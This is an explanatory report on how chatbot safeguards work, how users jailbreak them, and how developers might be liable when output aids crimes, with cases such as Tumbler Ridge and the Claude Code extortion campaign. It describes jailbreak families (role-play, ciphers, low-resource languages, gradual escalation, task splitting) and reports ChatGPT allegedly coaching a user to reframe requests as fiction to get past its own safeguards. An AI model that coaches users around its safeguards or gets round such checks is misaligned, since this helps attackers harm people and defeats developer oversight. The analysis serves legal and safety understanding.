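# Jailbroken chatbots and the liability of their developers when the output helps a crime

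## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the parties who may be liable

A chatbot is a service that lets people converse with a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to answer in ordinary language. The companies behind chatbots use safeguards, or guardrails, to try to prevent them from giving some kinds of help, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. Users can get around these safeguards through what they write to the chatbot. Some people have used chatbots to plan or commit crimes, which raises the question of whether the company, as well as the offender, is liable for the harm.

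Such cases are already in court. A woman has sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Assessing such claims requires an understanding of how a chatbot's safeguards work and what the law requires of the company that put them in place.

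### The path of one request

When a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's computers, the model also receives a system prompt, which the service has placed before the user's message. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes system prompts as natural-language instructions that users normally cannot see. Whoever runs the service writes these standing instructions, which may limit the chatbot to questions about a bank's accounts or tell it to ignore harmful requests. GovAI cites research in which telling a model to ignore harmful requests reduced harmful output.

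The model therefore has instructions from more than one source, and they can conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a "chain of command" for such conflicts, in which OpenAI's hard rules override anything that a user or a company building on the model asks for. A hard rule forbids the model from helping someone make a bomb, for example, whatever the system prompt contains. Users and companies can change lower-ranking defaults, such as tone. The chain of command describes intended behaviour, though, and OpenAI concedes that its models in use do not yet fully match it.

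A safety classifier, a separate AI system, also reads prompts or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two that run in sequence. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts the answer into a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can also steer a reply without blocking it by adding instructions to the system prompt in the middle of a conversation, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a request to its Claude Fable 5 model is blocked, Anthropic sends the request to an older model and notifies the user.

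Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. As a result, the chatbot refuses to help some programmers with ordinary work.

If no classifier intervenes, the next safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. The usual methods, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, are to show the model examples of requests and proper refusals to imitate, or to reward it during training for answers that human or AI raters prefer. This training changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge and abilities largely intact, which is one reason a differently worded request can sometimes get an answer the model was trained to withhold.

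OpenAI tested Astra on cybersecurity prompts that other AI systems had written to defeat OpenAI's models. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. No classifiers were running, so the scores measure the models alone rather than the whole product. They also don't show how often a chatbot fails to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberate attacks designed to beat the older models.

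The system then checks the answer itself on its way to the user. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity for patterns that tend to come before harmful text. When one appears, the system stops sending the answer until a further check confirms or dismisses the alarm.

Account monitoring works more slowly and over a longer span. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag conversations and trained staff who read the flagged ones in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police where it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries together for conduct that appears harmful only in the aggregate. This layer can catch a plan that someone has spread over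 weeks of innocent-looking questions. It also raises a legal issue that the other layers mostly do not, because once an employee has read a conversation, the company may find it hard to deny knowing about it.

Not every request passes through every layer. The two-stage blocking on Astra covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, while for violence OpenAI emphasises refusal training, flags and human review. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 do not cover fraud and scams without a hacking element, though Anthropic says separate classifiers block some of what they leave out. The presence of safety classifiers therefore does little to support a defence or an accusation until one knows whether any of them covered the subject in question.

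### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. The word comes from computer security, where it meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device such as a phone. In OpenAI's tests, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around refusal training, while Anthropic counts a way around any safeguard, including classifiers. The broader usage suits questions of liability better, because a victim's complaint is about the output of the whole product.

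Jailbreaks also differ greatly in what they allow a user to get from a model. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works on most harmful requests in a domain without having to be reworked for each one.

People can disagree about whether something was a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by prompting shortly after its general release in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. A report by Amazon researchers had larger consequences. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government placed export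 controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic accepted that the method got past a safeguard but classed the bypass as minor because weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument does at least separate whether a safeguard failed from how much the failure helped the user.

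Three other things often go by the same name.

In the most common case, a user asks a harmful question and the chatbot answers it without being tricked. The refusal training may have failed, or the developer's policy may have allowed the answer. OpenAI, for example, intends to permit factual and historical questions about violence. If a user worked to defeat the safeguards, the developer can point to that effort in court, and to terms of use that forbid it, but it has no such argument when the chatbot answered a plain question.

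In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or file, and the chatbot follows them when a user asks it to read that material. The user may well be the victim. OpenAI calls this "indirect" injection. It also uses the term "direct" injection for users' own attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Because the terms overlap, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by who wrote the text that caused the model to misbehave.

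Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. A person who has the weights can retrain the model, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo its safety training. Unlike prompting, retraining alters the product itself. The altered copy also runs on someone else's machine, where the developer's classifiers and account monitoring don't cover it. A claim against the developer then has to rest mainly on its decision to publish the weights and what it did before publishing them.

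### The possible defendants

The user is the obvious defendant. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners on criminal liability, argues that a chatbot's help leaves the user's own guilt essentially unchanged, just as a human accomplice's help would. The user chooses the requests, decides what to do with the answers, and is the only one who knows the plan from the start.

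The developer is the company that trained the model and, in most of the cases at issue, also runs the chatbot. It chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, sets the classifiers and decides when to release the model. If it runs the chatbot, it can also see users' conversations and close their accounts.

An integrator builds another company's model into its own service, as a bank does when it uses one to answer questions on its customer help page. The integrator writes the system prompt and deals directly with the end users. Anthropic advises integrators to keep an identifier for each call to the model and to consider requiring users to sign up. Integrators can also choose to send user identifiers to Anthropic or OpenAI. Without them, the developer may see dangerous requests coming from the bank's service but be unable to tell which of the bank's customers sent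 them. The integrator may be able to identify the customer but have no control over how the model was trained.

The original documents use different terms for these parties. OpenAI often uses "developer" for the company that builds on its model, the party this report calls an integrator. Anthropic calls that company an "operator", while Just Security reserves "operator" for a company that offers its own model to the public.

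The chatbot itself is not a defendant. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

### Civil claims and criminal charges

The same event can lead to both civil and criminal liability. In a civil case, the injured person, or the family of someone who died, sues and usually asks for money. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and a court can punish the defendant. In the United States, a civil plaintiff normally has to prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors who think it 60 per cent likely that a company did what it is accused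 of should therefore find against it in an ordinary civil suit but acquit it of a crime.

Negligence, the most familiar civil claim, does not require intent to harm. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the harm. OpenAI's reply in the Florida case concerns the duty of care, since a company that could not have foreseen a danger often has no duty to guard against it.

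Product liability depends on whether a product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, rather than on how the maker behaved. In principle, a careful maker can still be liable, but courts that examine a design often ask whether a safer one was feasible, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Makers must also guard against misuse they should have foreseen. Negligence and product liability claims both face the objection that the user's crime was a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the company's fault and the injury.

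Secondary liability is liability, civil or criminal, for helping or encouraging a wrong that someone else commits. It is the natural theory to apply to a chatbot developer because the user is nearly always the person who fires the gun or sends the ransom note.

Most crimes also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. A person acts with intent when they aim to bring the crime about, and with knowledge when they are aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. Deliberately avoiding those facts can count as knowing them. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and going ahead regardless. The US Supreme Court held in 1909 that a company can be guilty through what its employees do in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. Because a company has no mind of its own, investigators look at what particular people there read, wrote and decided. To convict someone of helping another's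 crime, prosecutors generally need to prove a specific intent that the crime succeed, according to Just Security.

### The order of questions

Anyone judging such a case does best to establish first what happened. The record of the conversation should show which model answered, through whose service, and whether the user bypassed a safeguard or merely asked. These facts can make much of the later argument unnecessary, for instance if the dangerous passage came from a planted file.

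A successful jailbreak does not settle whether the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. If that is right, the safeguards have to be compared with what a careful developer would have had in place for that danger, and the developer's response to warning signs also has to be considered.

How much a chatbot's output helped a crime depends on what else the user had available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the user would gain nothing.

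It makes sense only then to ask which claim or charge fits, because negligence, product defect and criminal assistance each require different facts about care, causation and state of mind. The remaining question is whether any law protects the developer even if the facts support liability.

American courts often decide whether the law allows a claim before the facts are established. A defendant can ask for dismissal before the two sides exchange evidence, and the judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. An early ruling may therefore leave open what the chatbot did.

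## Establishing what the chatbot did in a given case

Usually only the user and the company can read a chatbot conversation while it is happening. A Mother Jones (2026) investigation of attackers who used ChatGPT contrasts this with social media, where strangers may see an alarming post and report it. After an attack, the user is often dead or in custody, so anyone who wants to know what the chatbot did depends on the company's records, what the police find, and the passages that lawyers and journalists choose to publish.

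### What each record can prove

The chat log, which records each message and its time, is the best evidence of what the user asked and what the chatbot answered. In the Florida State University case, local television station WCTV obtained the log from a state's attorney's office and compared it with the police timeline. According to WCTV, as quoted by Mother Jones, Phoenix Ikner, the 20-year-old accused of the shooting, asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before he began firing. ChatGPT told him and offered to adapt the answer if he had a different model. The timing makes it hard to argue that the exchange was unrelated to the attack, but it doesn't show that he needed the answer. To establish that, an investigator would have to find out what he already knew about guns.

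A log also belongs to an account, which someone still has to connect to a person. After learning of the Florida shooting, OpenAI found an account that it cautiously described as "believed to be associated with the suspect" and reported it to the police. Login records, payment details and the suspect's own phone or computer can usually establish the connection.

Excerpts from a chat log are much weaker evidence than the full log. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. Victims, their relatives and the province are suing OpenAI in a federal court in California, and their complaints quote her conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI accuses them of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the company's motion, in which OpenAI says ChatGPT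 refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help.

Those numbers are hard to interpret without a total. The News International's *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter plan attack and avoid detection, lawsuit alleges* (2026) cites an Associated Press report on the amended suit, according to which she and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged nearly 29,000 messages. If the two counts cover the same period, ChatGPT's refusals make up about 6 per cent of all messages, or about 12 per cent of its own replies if it wrote half of them. To judge the safeguards, we would need to know how many of her requests were dangerous, and neither side's count shows that. The 1,800 refusals could cover nearly all of her dangerous requests, or she could have made several thousand and often got what she asked for. Because the system treated her request as a problem each time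 it refused, the number that OpenAI cites in its defence may also help the plaintiffs show that there were warning signs.

Second-hand descriptions of a log also change in retelling. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes alleged advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, which draws on the amended suit, more specifically mentions a high-capacity magazine. In *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that the chatbot told the shooter how to make 3D-printed guns. Helping with a magazine is different from helping with a gun, and one would have to read the exchange itself to know which the chatbot did.

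The public may never be able to read all of the chatbot's output. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the quoted conversations wholesale, but she let the parties black out specific operational guidance for making explosives or other weapons. The redactions are a sensible precaution, but they hide the passages an outsider would need to judge how dangerous the output was. She left the complete logs, which the plaintiffs had filed as an exhibit, to negotiation between the parties and a later motion.

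The account history records when someone opened an account, when the company flagged or banned it, and which other accounts the same person may have used. It mainly helps show which accounts the company could have connected. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and says it discovered her second one only after the shooting. Whether it could have linked the accounts sooner depends on what they had in common, such as a device or phone number. The conversations may also have contained a link. Arab News' *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), another Associated Press report on the filing, describes her telling ChatGPT that OpenAI had deactivated her previous account for violent content. A chatbot can receive a message like that without any employee learning of it.

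To find out what employees knew, investigators need the internal review file, which holds the automated flags, the reviewers' notes and the staff's messages. In June 2025 OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about Van Rootselaar, and the company decided against it. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, while OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". Both statements could be true, since a worried reviewer can recommend a referral in a case that falls short of the company's threshold. The notes should show what the reviewers had read and why their superiors disagreed.

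The easiest record to overlook is the system version, which consists of the model that answered, the system prompt, and the classifiers with their settings on that day. Without it, nobody can tell whether a bad answer got past a safeguard or whether no safeguard covered the subject. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for the user to get. OpenAI disputes this with a passage from the log. After several of what it calls safe-completion responses, she wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. Her complaint suggests that the new version was stricter with her, but testing the old and new versions on the same prompts would provide much better evidence. If she did move to another chatbot, another company holds part of the record.

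Evidence from outside the chatbot companies, such as purchases, searches and messages to friends, can confirm that a user acted on a chatbot's advice, or show that the plan was older than the conversation. paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), a Canadian Press report, quotes a police spokesman as saying that investigators had sought information from various digital platforms and that every company asked had complied. Local police had also dealt with the shooter before the attack. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns there that were later returned. She did not use those guns in the attack.

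### Why the same prompt may get a different answer later

A lawyer or reporter can check how a chatbot behaves by typing the question in again. This is worth doing, but it is easy to read too much into the result.

A language model generates its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same model can refuse a borderline request and then answer it a minute later. The answer also depends on everything that came before the question. Repeating the question in a new conversation leaves out that context, which may have included weeks of talk about a novel or details the service had saved from earlier chats. Companies also replace models, rewrite system prompts and adjust classifiers, often without changing the product's name.

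The reporter for Mother Jones ran such tests about a year after the Florida shooting. In late March 2026 he asked ChatGPT how to keep a common rifle working reliably, without revealing any violent purpose, and received a seven-point list. In early April he added that he planned to practise shooting a lot of things in a short time, and ChatGPT again gave him detailed tips and some encouragement. A follow-up investigation by Mother Jones (2026) describes another exchange in which ChatGPT laid out a training plan for making quick decisions under pressure. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine isn't neutral, but anyone can repeat tests like these. The tests are good evidence that ChatGPT would still help with such requests in spring 2026, but the log is the evidence for what it told Ikner in April 2025.

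A refusal on a later test is even weaker evidence of what the chatbot did originally. A senior figure in the AI industry told Mother Jones that recent training had improved ChatGPT's guardrails. If so, a test run today would make last year's product look safer than it was. Companies also change how they handle accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI told Canadian officials that under its revised rules it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

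A fairer reconstruction would restore the old model with its old system prompt and classifiers, feed in the whole conversation up to the disputed answer, and run it many times. If the restored system gives the harmful answer in 97 runs out of 100, the original answer was normal behaviour for that product. If it does so in only 3, the user was lucky or kept trying, and it should be possible to tell which from the log. Normally only the developer has the parts needed for this test, so a plaintiff has good reason to ask the developer early on to preserve them.

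### Four kinds of case

With the records in hand, most cases can be sorted by how the user came to get the help.

- **Plain question.** The user asked and the chatbot answered, without any trick.
- **Reworded request.** The chatbot refused at first, then gave way when the user put the request differently.
- **Deliberate jailbreak.** The user set out to defeat the safeguards, for example with a false identity or a method learned from others.
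- **Flagged user.** The company noticed the user and took some action, and the user carried on.

A reworded request that succeeds can count as a jailbreak in the broad sense, but it is listed separately because the user's purpose may be different. Someone who adds, after a refusal, that the question is for a novel may be telling the truth. Messages about the safeguards themselves are better evidence that the user was trying to defeat them. The flagged user is listed because of what the company knew, and may have obtained the help in any of the other ways.

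In the Las Vegas explosion, the user appears to have got answers from ChatGPT without jailbreaking it. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel. He shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven people. He had used ChatGPT for feedback on using explosives and evading surveillance. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. This statement addresses how useful the answers were to him, but it implies that ChatGPT did answer and does not suggest that he had to trick it first.

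The published parts of the Florida log also contain plain questions. Besides the one about the shotgun, Ikner asked when the student union would be busiest and what happens to school shooters in court, and he wrote about suicide. Futurism also reports questions about ammunition and about how the country would react to a shooting. A criminology student could have sent several of these, and a safeguard that checks one message at a time would probably not block them. They are much more worrying when they come from one person who is also writing about suicide. Law360 reports OpenAI's position that it could not have known his plans, and that position has to be tested against the whole sequence of messages. The log was also part of what prompted Florida's attorney general to investigate OpenAI.

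It is harder to establish what ChatGPT did before a stabbing in Finland. In May 2025 a teenage boy attacked three 14-year-old girls at his school after using ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to a CNN report based on court documents. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing tactics, concealing evidence and mass killings. These descriptions cover only what he asked, and without the replies one can't tell whether ChatGPT helped him freely, refused at first and then helped, or mostly refused.

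The clearest deliberate jailbreaks are in computer crime. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The attacker's standing instructions to the agent falsely described the work as authorised security testing. In November 2025 the company described an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and broke the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented login details that did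 not work.

These accounts come from Anthropic, which built Claude and watched the attackers use it. Anthropic is well placed to know what happened, but it also decides what to publish. Outsiders can't check how often Claude refused before it complied because they don't have a full log.

Tumbler Ridge involves at least two of the four kinds and perhaps three. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account for scenarios involving gun violence. The company banned the account after the staff debate, but she created another and kept talking to ChatGPT about violence. She carried out the attack eight months after the ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police to the banned account. No one seriously disputes that OpenAI had flagged her.

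How she got the help is still only alleged. In September 2026, Mother Jones described conversations on the second account without disclosing its sources. According to paNOW, the article says that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fictional or hypothetical, and that it discussed how a particular gun would perform in a crowded classroom after she added one such word to a question. If that is accurate, the chatbot suggested how to reword the request and then answered it. OpenAI did not respond to the Canadian Press's requests for comment at the time. The December 2026 court filing gives the story stronger support because the plaintiffs quote chat logs in it, and Arab News also describes ChatGPT coaching her on how to avoid detection. As TechCrunch observed in its coverage of the motion, OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation does not necessarily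 deny that the chatbot wrote those passages.

The full log is needed to decide whether to call this a deliberate jailbreak, because it should show whether the user or the chatbot raised the idea first. A user who has already lost one account and asks how to avoid losing the next is clearly trying to get past the safeguards, while one who only follows the chatbot's suggestion has done much less to defeat them.

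In some of the grimmest cases, the user never asked for forbidden help. A lawsuit over a killing in Connecticut in August 2025 alleges that ChatGPT fed a man's paranoid beliefs about his 83-year-old mother before he killed her and himself. Another suit, filed in March 2026, alleges that Google's Gemini sent a man in Florida on delusional missions, one of which took him, armed, to the area around Miami's airport. Google replied that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect. In Pittsburgh, a man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and used it to justify his thinking, according to court documents. In such cases, the relevant records are the chatbot's replies over weeks or months, because a search for a single dangerous answer could miss the problem.

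A suit reported in November 2026 over an alleged murder plot in North Carolina will raise the same questions, starting with what the user asked and whether the chatbot first refused.

### Whether the violent cases involved a jailbreak

Of the four attacks described here in which the attacker used ChatGPT to prepare, there is public evidence of a jailbreak only for Tumbler Ridge. That evidence consists of quotations chosen by the plaintiffs and passages from an article with undisclosed sources. The attackers in Las Vegas and Florida appear to have asked plain questions, and whether the attacker in Finland used a jailbreak is unknown. On current public evidence, "jailbroken chatbot" is a poor description of the best-known violent cases. Fuller logs could change this, since a user may have tried tricks in unpublished parts of the conversation.

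The phrase "jailbroken chatbot" implies that the product was sound until the user broke it. That reasonably describes the espionage campaign, whose operators worked hard to deceive the model. The published log in the Florida case suggests a different problem. ChatGPT apparently answered a question about a shotgun as it might have answered a hunter, and it is unresolved whether the earlier messages should have changed the answer. Making a model far more resistant to jailbreaks might not prevent this kind of failure.

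Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI judged one of the shooter's accounts dangerous enough to close. Focusing on a jailbreak can obscure this, and what OpenAI did about her after the ban deserves at least as much attention as the wording she used to get an answer on her second account.

### The cases that stay out of sight

The known cases are a small and unusual sample. A case comes to light when an attack leads the police to the suspect's accounts, when somebody sues or leaks information, or when a company publishes it. Nobody outside the companies can count the people who gave up after a refusal, or the attackers whose chatbot use was never discovered. These cases therefore don't show how often chatbots help with crimes or how often their safeguards work.

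Specialists who assess threats of violence for schools, employers and the police see more cases than the public does. One of them told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces. Others confirmed that chatbots besides ChatGPT had been involved in urgent cases, but would not name them. ChatGPT may be prominent in the public cases largely because it has more than 800 million users, so its prominence does not prove that its rivals are safer.

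Business accounts may be particularly hard for OpenAI to monitor. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans, whose terms largely keep conversations from the company. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an AI industry source told Mother Jones that it probably cannot see when a worker begins to fantasise about violence on one.

The sample probably also misrepresents how common jailbreaks are. After an attack, police can trace plain questions asked from an account in the attacker's own name. Someone skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may also be better at hiding the account, so the violent cases that surface could underrepresent jailbreaks. The threat reports that companies publish may overrepresent them, because an elaborate campaign is more instructive to report than a case in which a thief asked an ordinary question and got an answer.

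## How users get chatbots past their safeguards

Most jailbreaks are just text typed into the chatbot. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, notes that such attacks need no access to a model's weights or training data, so anyone who can use the chatbot can attempt one. The prompts vary widely, but they exploit a few weaknesses in how developers train and check their models.

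### Why refusal training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks that later surveys build on. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so placing harmless-looking instructions around a dangerous request can make the model more likely to answer.

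The other cause is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training does not cover everything the model can do. A model learns from an enormous range of text, including rare languages, computer code and unusual formats. Far fewer examples teach it to refuse, and they leave out many of these forms. The model may therefore be able to process a request in a form that its refusal training did not cover.

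*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds lack of robustness as a third cause of jailbreaks. The safety training covered the subject, but with so few examples that a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer. The taxonomy also includes attacks that mix several causes, and mixing seems to be normal. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) covers 1,364 attempts by 48 master's students to get a small Italian model to misbehave, most of which used more than one technique.

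*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the average internal activity of small open models on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. It found one pattern of activity that tracks whether a request is harmful and a separate one that tracks refusal. Giving the model a false persona suppressed the refusal pattern but left the harm pattern in place. Rewording the request had roughly the opposite effect. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both patterns, so the model's internal activity was much like its activity on a harmless request.

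The harm pattern came back while the model was writing its answer, though more weakly for code. By then the model was already set on answering. Chua and colleagues therefore trained two models so that the harm and refusal patterns occurred together, which cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks to about a fifth of what it had been. They found the same structure in five families of models, but commercial chatbots are much larger and may differ.

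The harm pattern matters more to whether another safeguard was feasible. If harmful text leaves a measurable trace while the model is writing it, a developer can build a monitor that stops the answer partway through, as OpenAI does for some higher-risk uses. The pattern should not be treated as knowledge in the legal sense, because a company does not know what a pattern of numbers inside its model registers.

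### False context and role-play

A user can place a dangerous request in a setting that makes it seem acceptable, such as a novel, a research project or an authorised security test, or can ask the chatbot to play a character who would answer. These methods mainly exploit competing objectives. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that they draw on the ability to adopt a role, which some developers deliberately train into their models. A developer can't simply remove that ability, because novelists and teachers use it too.

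The technique requires very little skill. Students used it in about half of their conversations in Giarrusso and colleagues' study, and 15.1 per cent of those conversations succeeded, compared with 6.4 per cent of those in which a student simply asked. Some of the tasks were mild, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, so these figures are more useful for comparing techniques than for judging the danger to the public.

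A larger test gave similar results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tried eleven kinds of single-message attack on eight models with downloadable weights. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. Role-play and ready-made templates were one of the two most effective categories of attack, and requests about violent crime and weapons of mass harm showed the largest increases. The unsafe share rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, which implies that it hardly changed for the five larger ones as a group. The test used requests that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve systems, and it covered models rather than finished products, so the 11.08 and 18.65 per cent figures do not show how often a commercial chatbot fails.

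False context defeats refusal training but often fails against a separate classifier, which only has to judge the text and isn't asked to play a part. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks of various kinds against the company's classifier for dangerous biology. Most almost never got past it. This is less reassuring for violence, because ChatGPT may have nothing that immediately blocks an answer once a user gets past its refusal training.

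Classifiers are also poor at detecting false claims about who the user is. A real security tester could have described the work in the same way as the Claude Code extortionist. To tell the two apart, a developer has to check the customer's identity or notice that the targets never agreed to a test.

### Disguised and encoded text

Users can also reword a request without changing its meaning, by misspelling words, writing in a cipher, presenting it as computer code or using a language with little online text. This exploits mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand requests in forms that its safety training didn't cover. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* that developers concentrate safety training on English and a few other dominant languages, while models have become capable in many more.

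A disguised request works only if the model can decode it. In Giarrusso and colleagues' study, encoding and similar disguises had the lowest success rate of any family of techniques, at 9.4 per cent, perhaps because the small model often couldn't decode the message. Zhu and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that its weaker Haiku 4.5 could not. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to disguises that would only confuse a weaker one, unless its safety training improves at the same pace.

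Disguising a request can defeat both refusal training and classifiers, if the classifier cannot read the text either. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the most elaborate ciphers got past the biology classifier more than half the time, but they also made the model's answers much worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Building a new cipher takes ingenuity and patience, but someone whose own language has weaker safeguards needs no skill to get past them and may not realise they are weaker.

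The natural defence is to check what the text means rather than how it looks. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate detector on prompts in 11 languages to group prompts by purpose, whatever their language. On languages absent from its training, the detector scored 97.1 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They produced their examples by translating English prompts, so the score shows that detection carries over between languages, but not that the detector would catch a new kind of jailbreak. A developer can also decode the chatbot's answer before checking it, as Maple and colleagues did when grading replies in their benchmark.

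### Gradual escalation over many turns

Some users begin with innocent questions and move in small steps towards what they want. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, attributes the success of this approach largely to training data. Most safety examples consist of one question and one answer, and a model trained on them may refuse less reliably late in a long conversation.

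One such attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time on average against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. It worked in 35.5 per cent of attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 53 per cent on OpenAI's o1-mini, which were among the hardest models to break overall. Some machine-optimised prompts that broke nearly every older model almost never worked on these two. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the contrast shows that progress against one family of attacks doesn't automatically carry over to another.

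Gradual escalation defeats refusal training and any classifier that reads messages one at a time. Xu and colleagues found that even a detector that reads the model's internal state reduced the success of an escalating attack by only 32 per cent on one model and 46 per cent on another. The detector also did badly against an attack that used translation, but it cut the success of the other eleven attacks they tested by at least 96 per cent.

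It is better to judge the conversation as a whole, but this is difficult. Giarrusso and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks, many of them several messages long, and asked whether the user was attempting one. It identified 65.9 per cent, or 78 per cent when also given a description of the known techniques. A stronger model would probably do better now, but it would still have difficulty telling some users apart, because a worried parent, a crime novelist and someone planning an attack may ask many of the same questions in the same order.

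Escalation takes patience but no technical skill, and a user can do it by accident. Over weeks of conversation, the subject may drift from loneliness to anger to weapons without the user planning to wear down the safeguards. Escalation is therefore the family of techniques most relevant to the violent cases, and the one where it is hardest to say whether a jailbreak took place.

### Splitting a task into innocent parts

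Users can split a task into requests that are each harmless and combine the answers later. The operators of the espionage campaign run through Claude did this and also gave it a false context.

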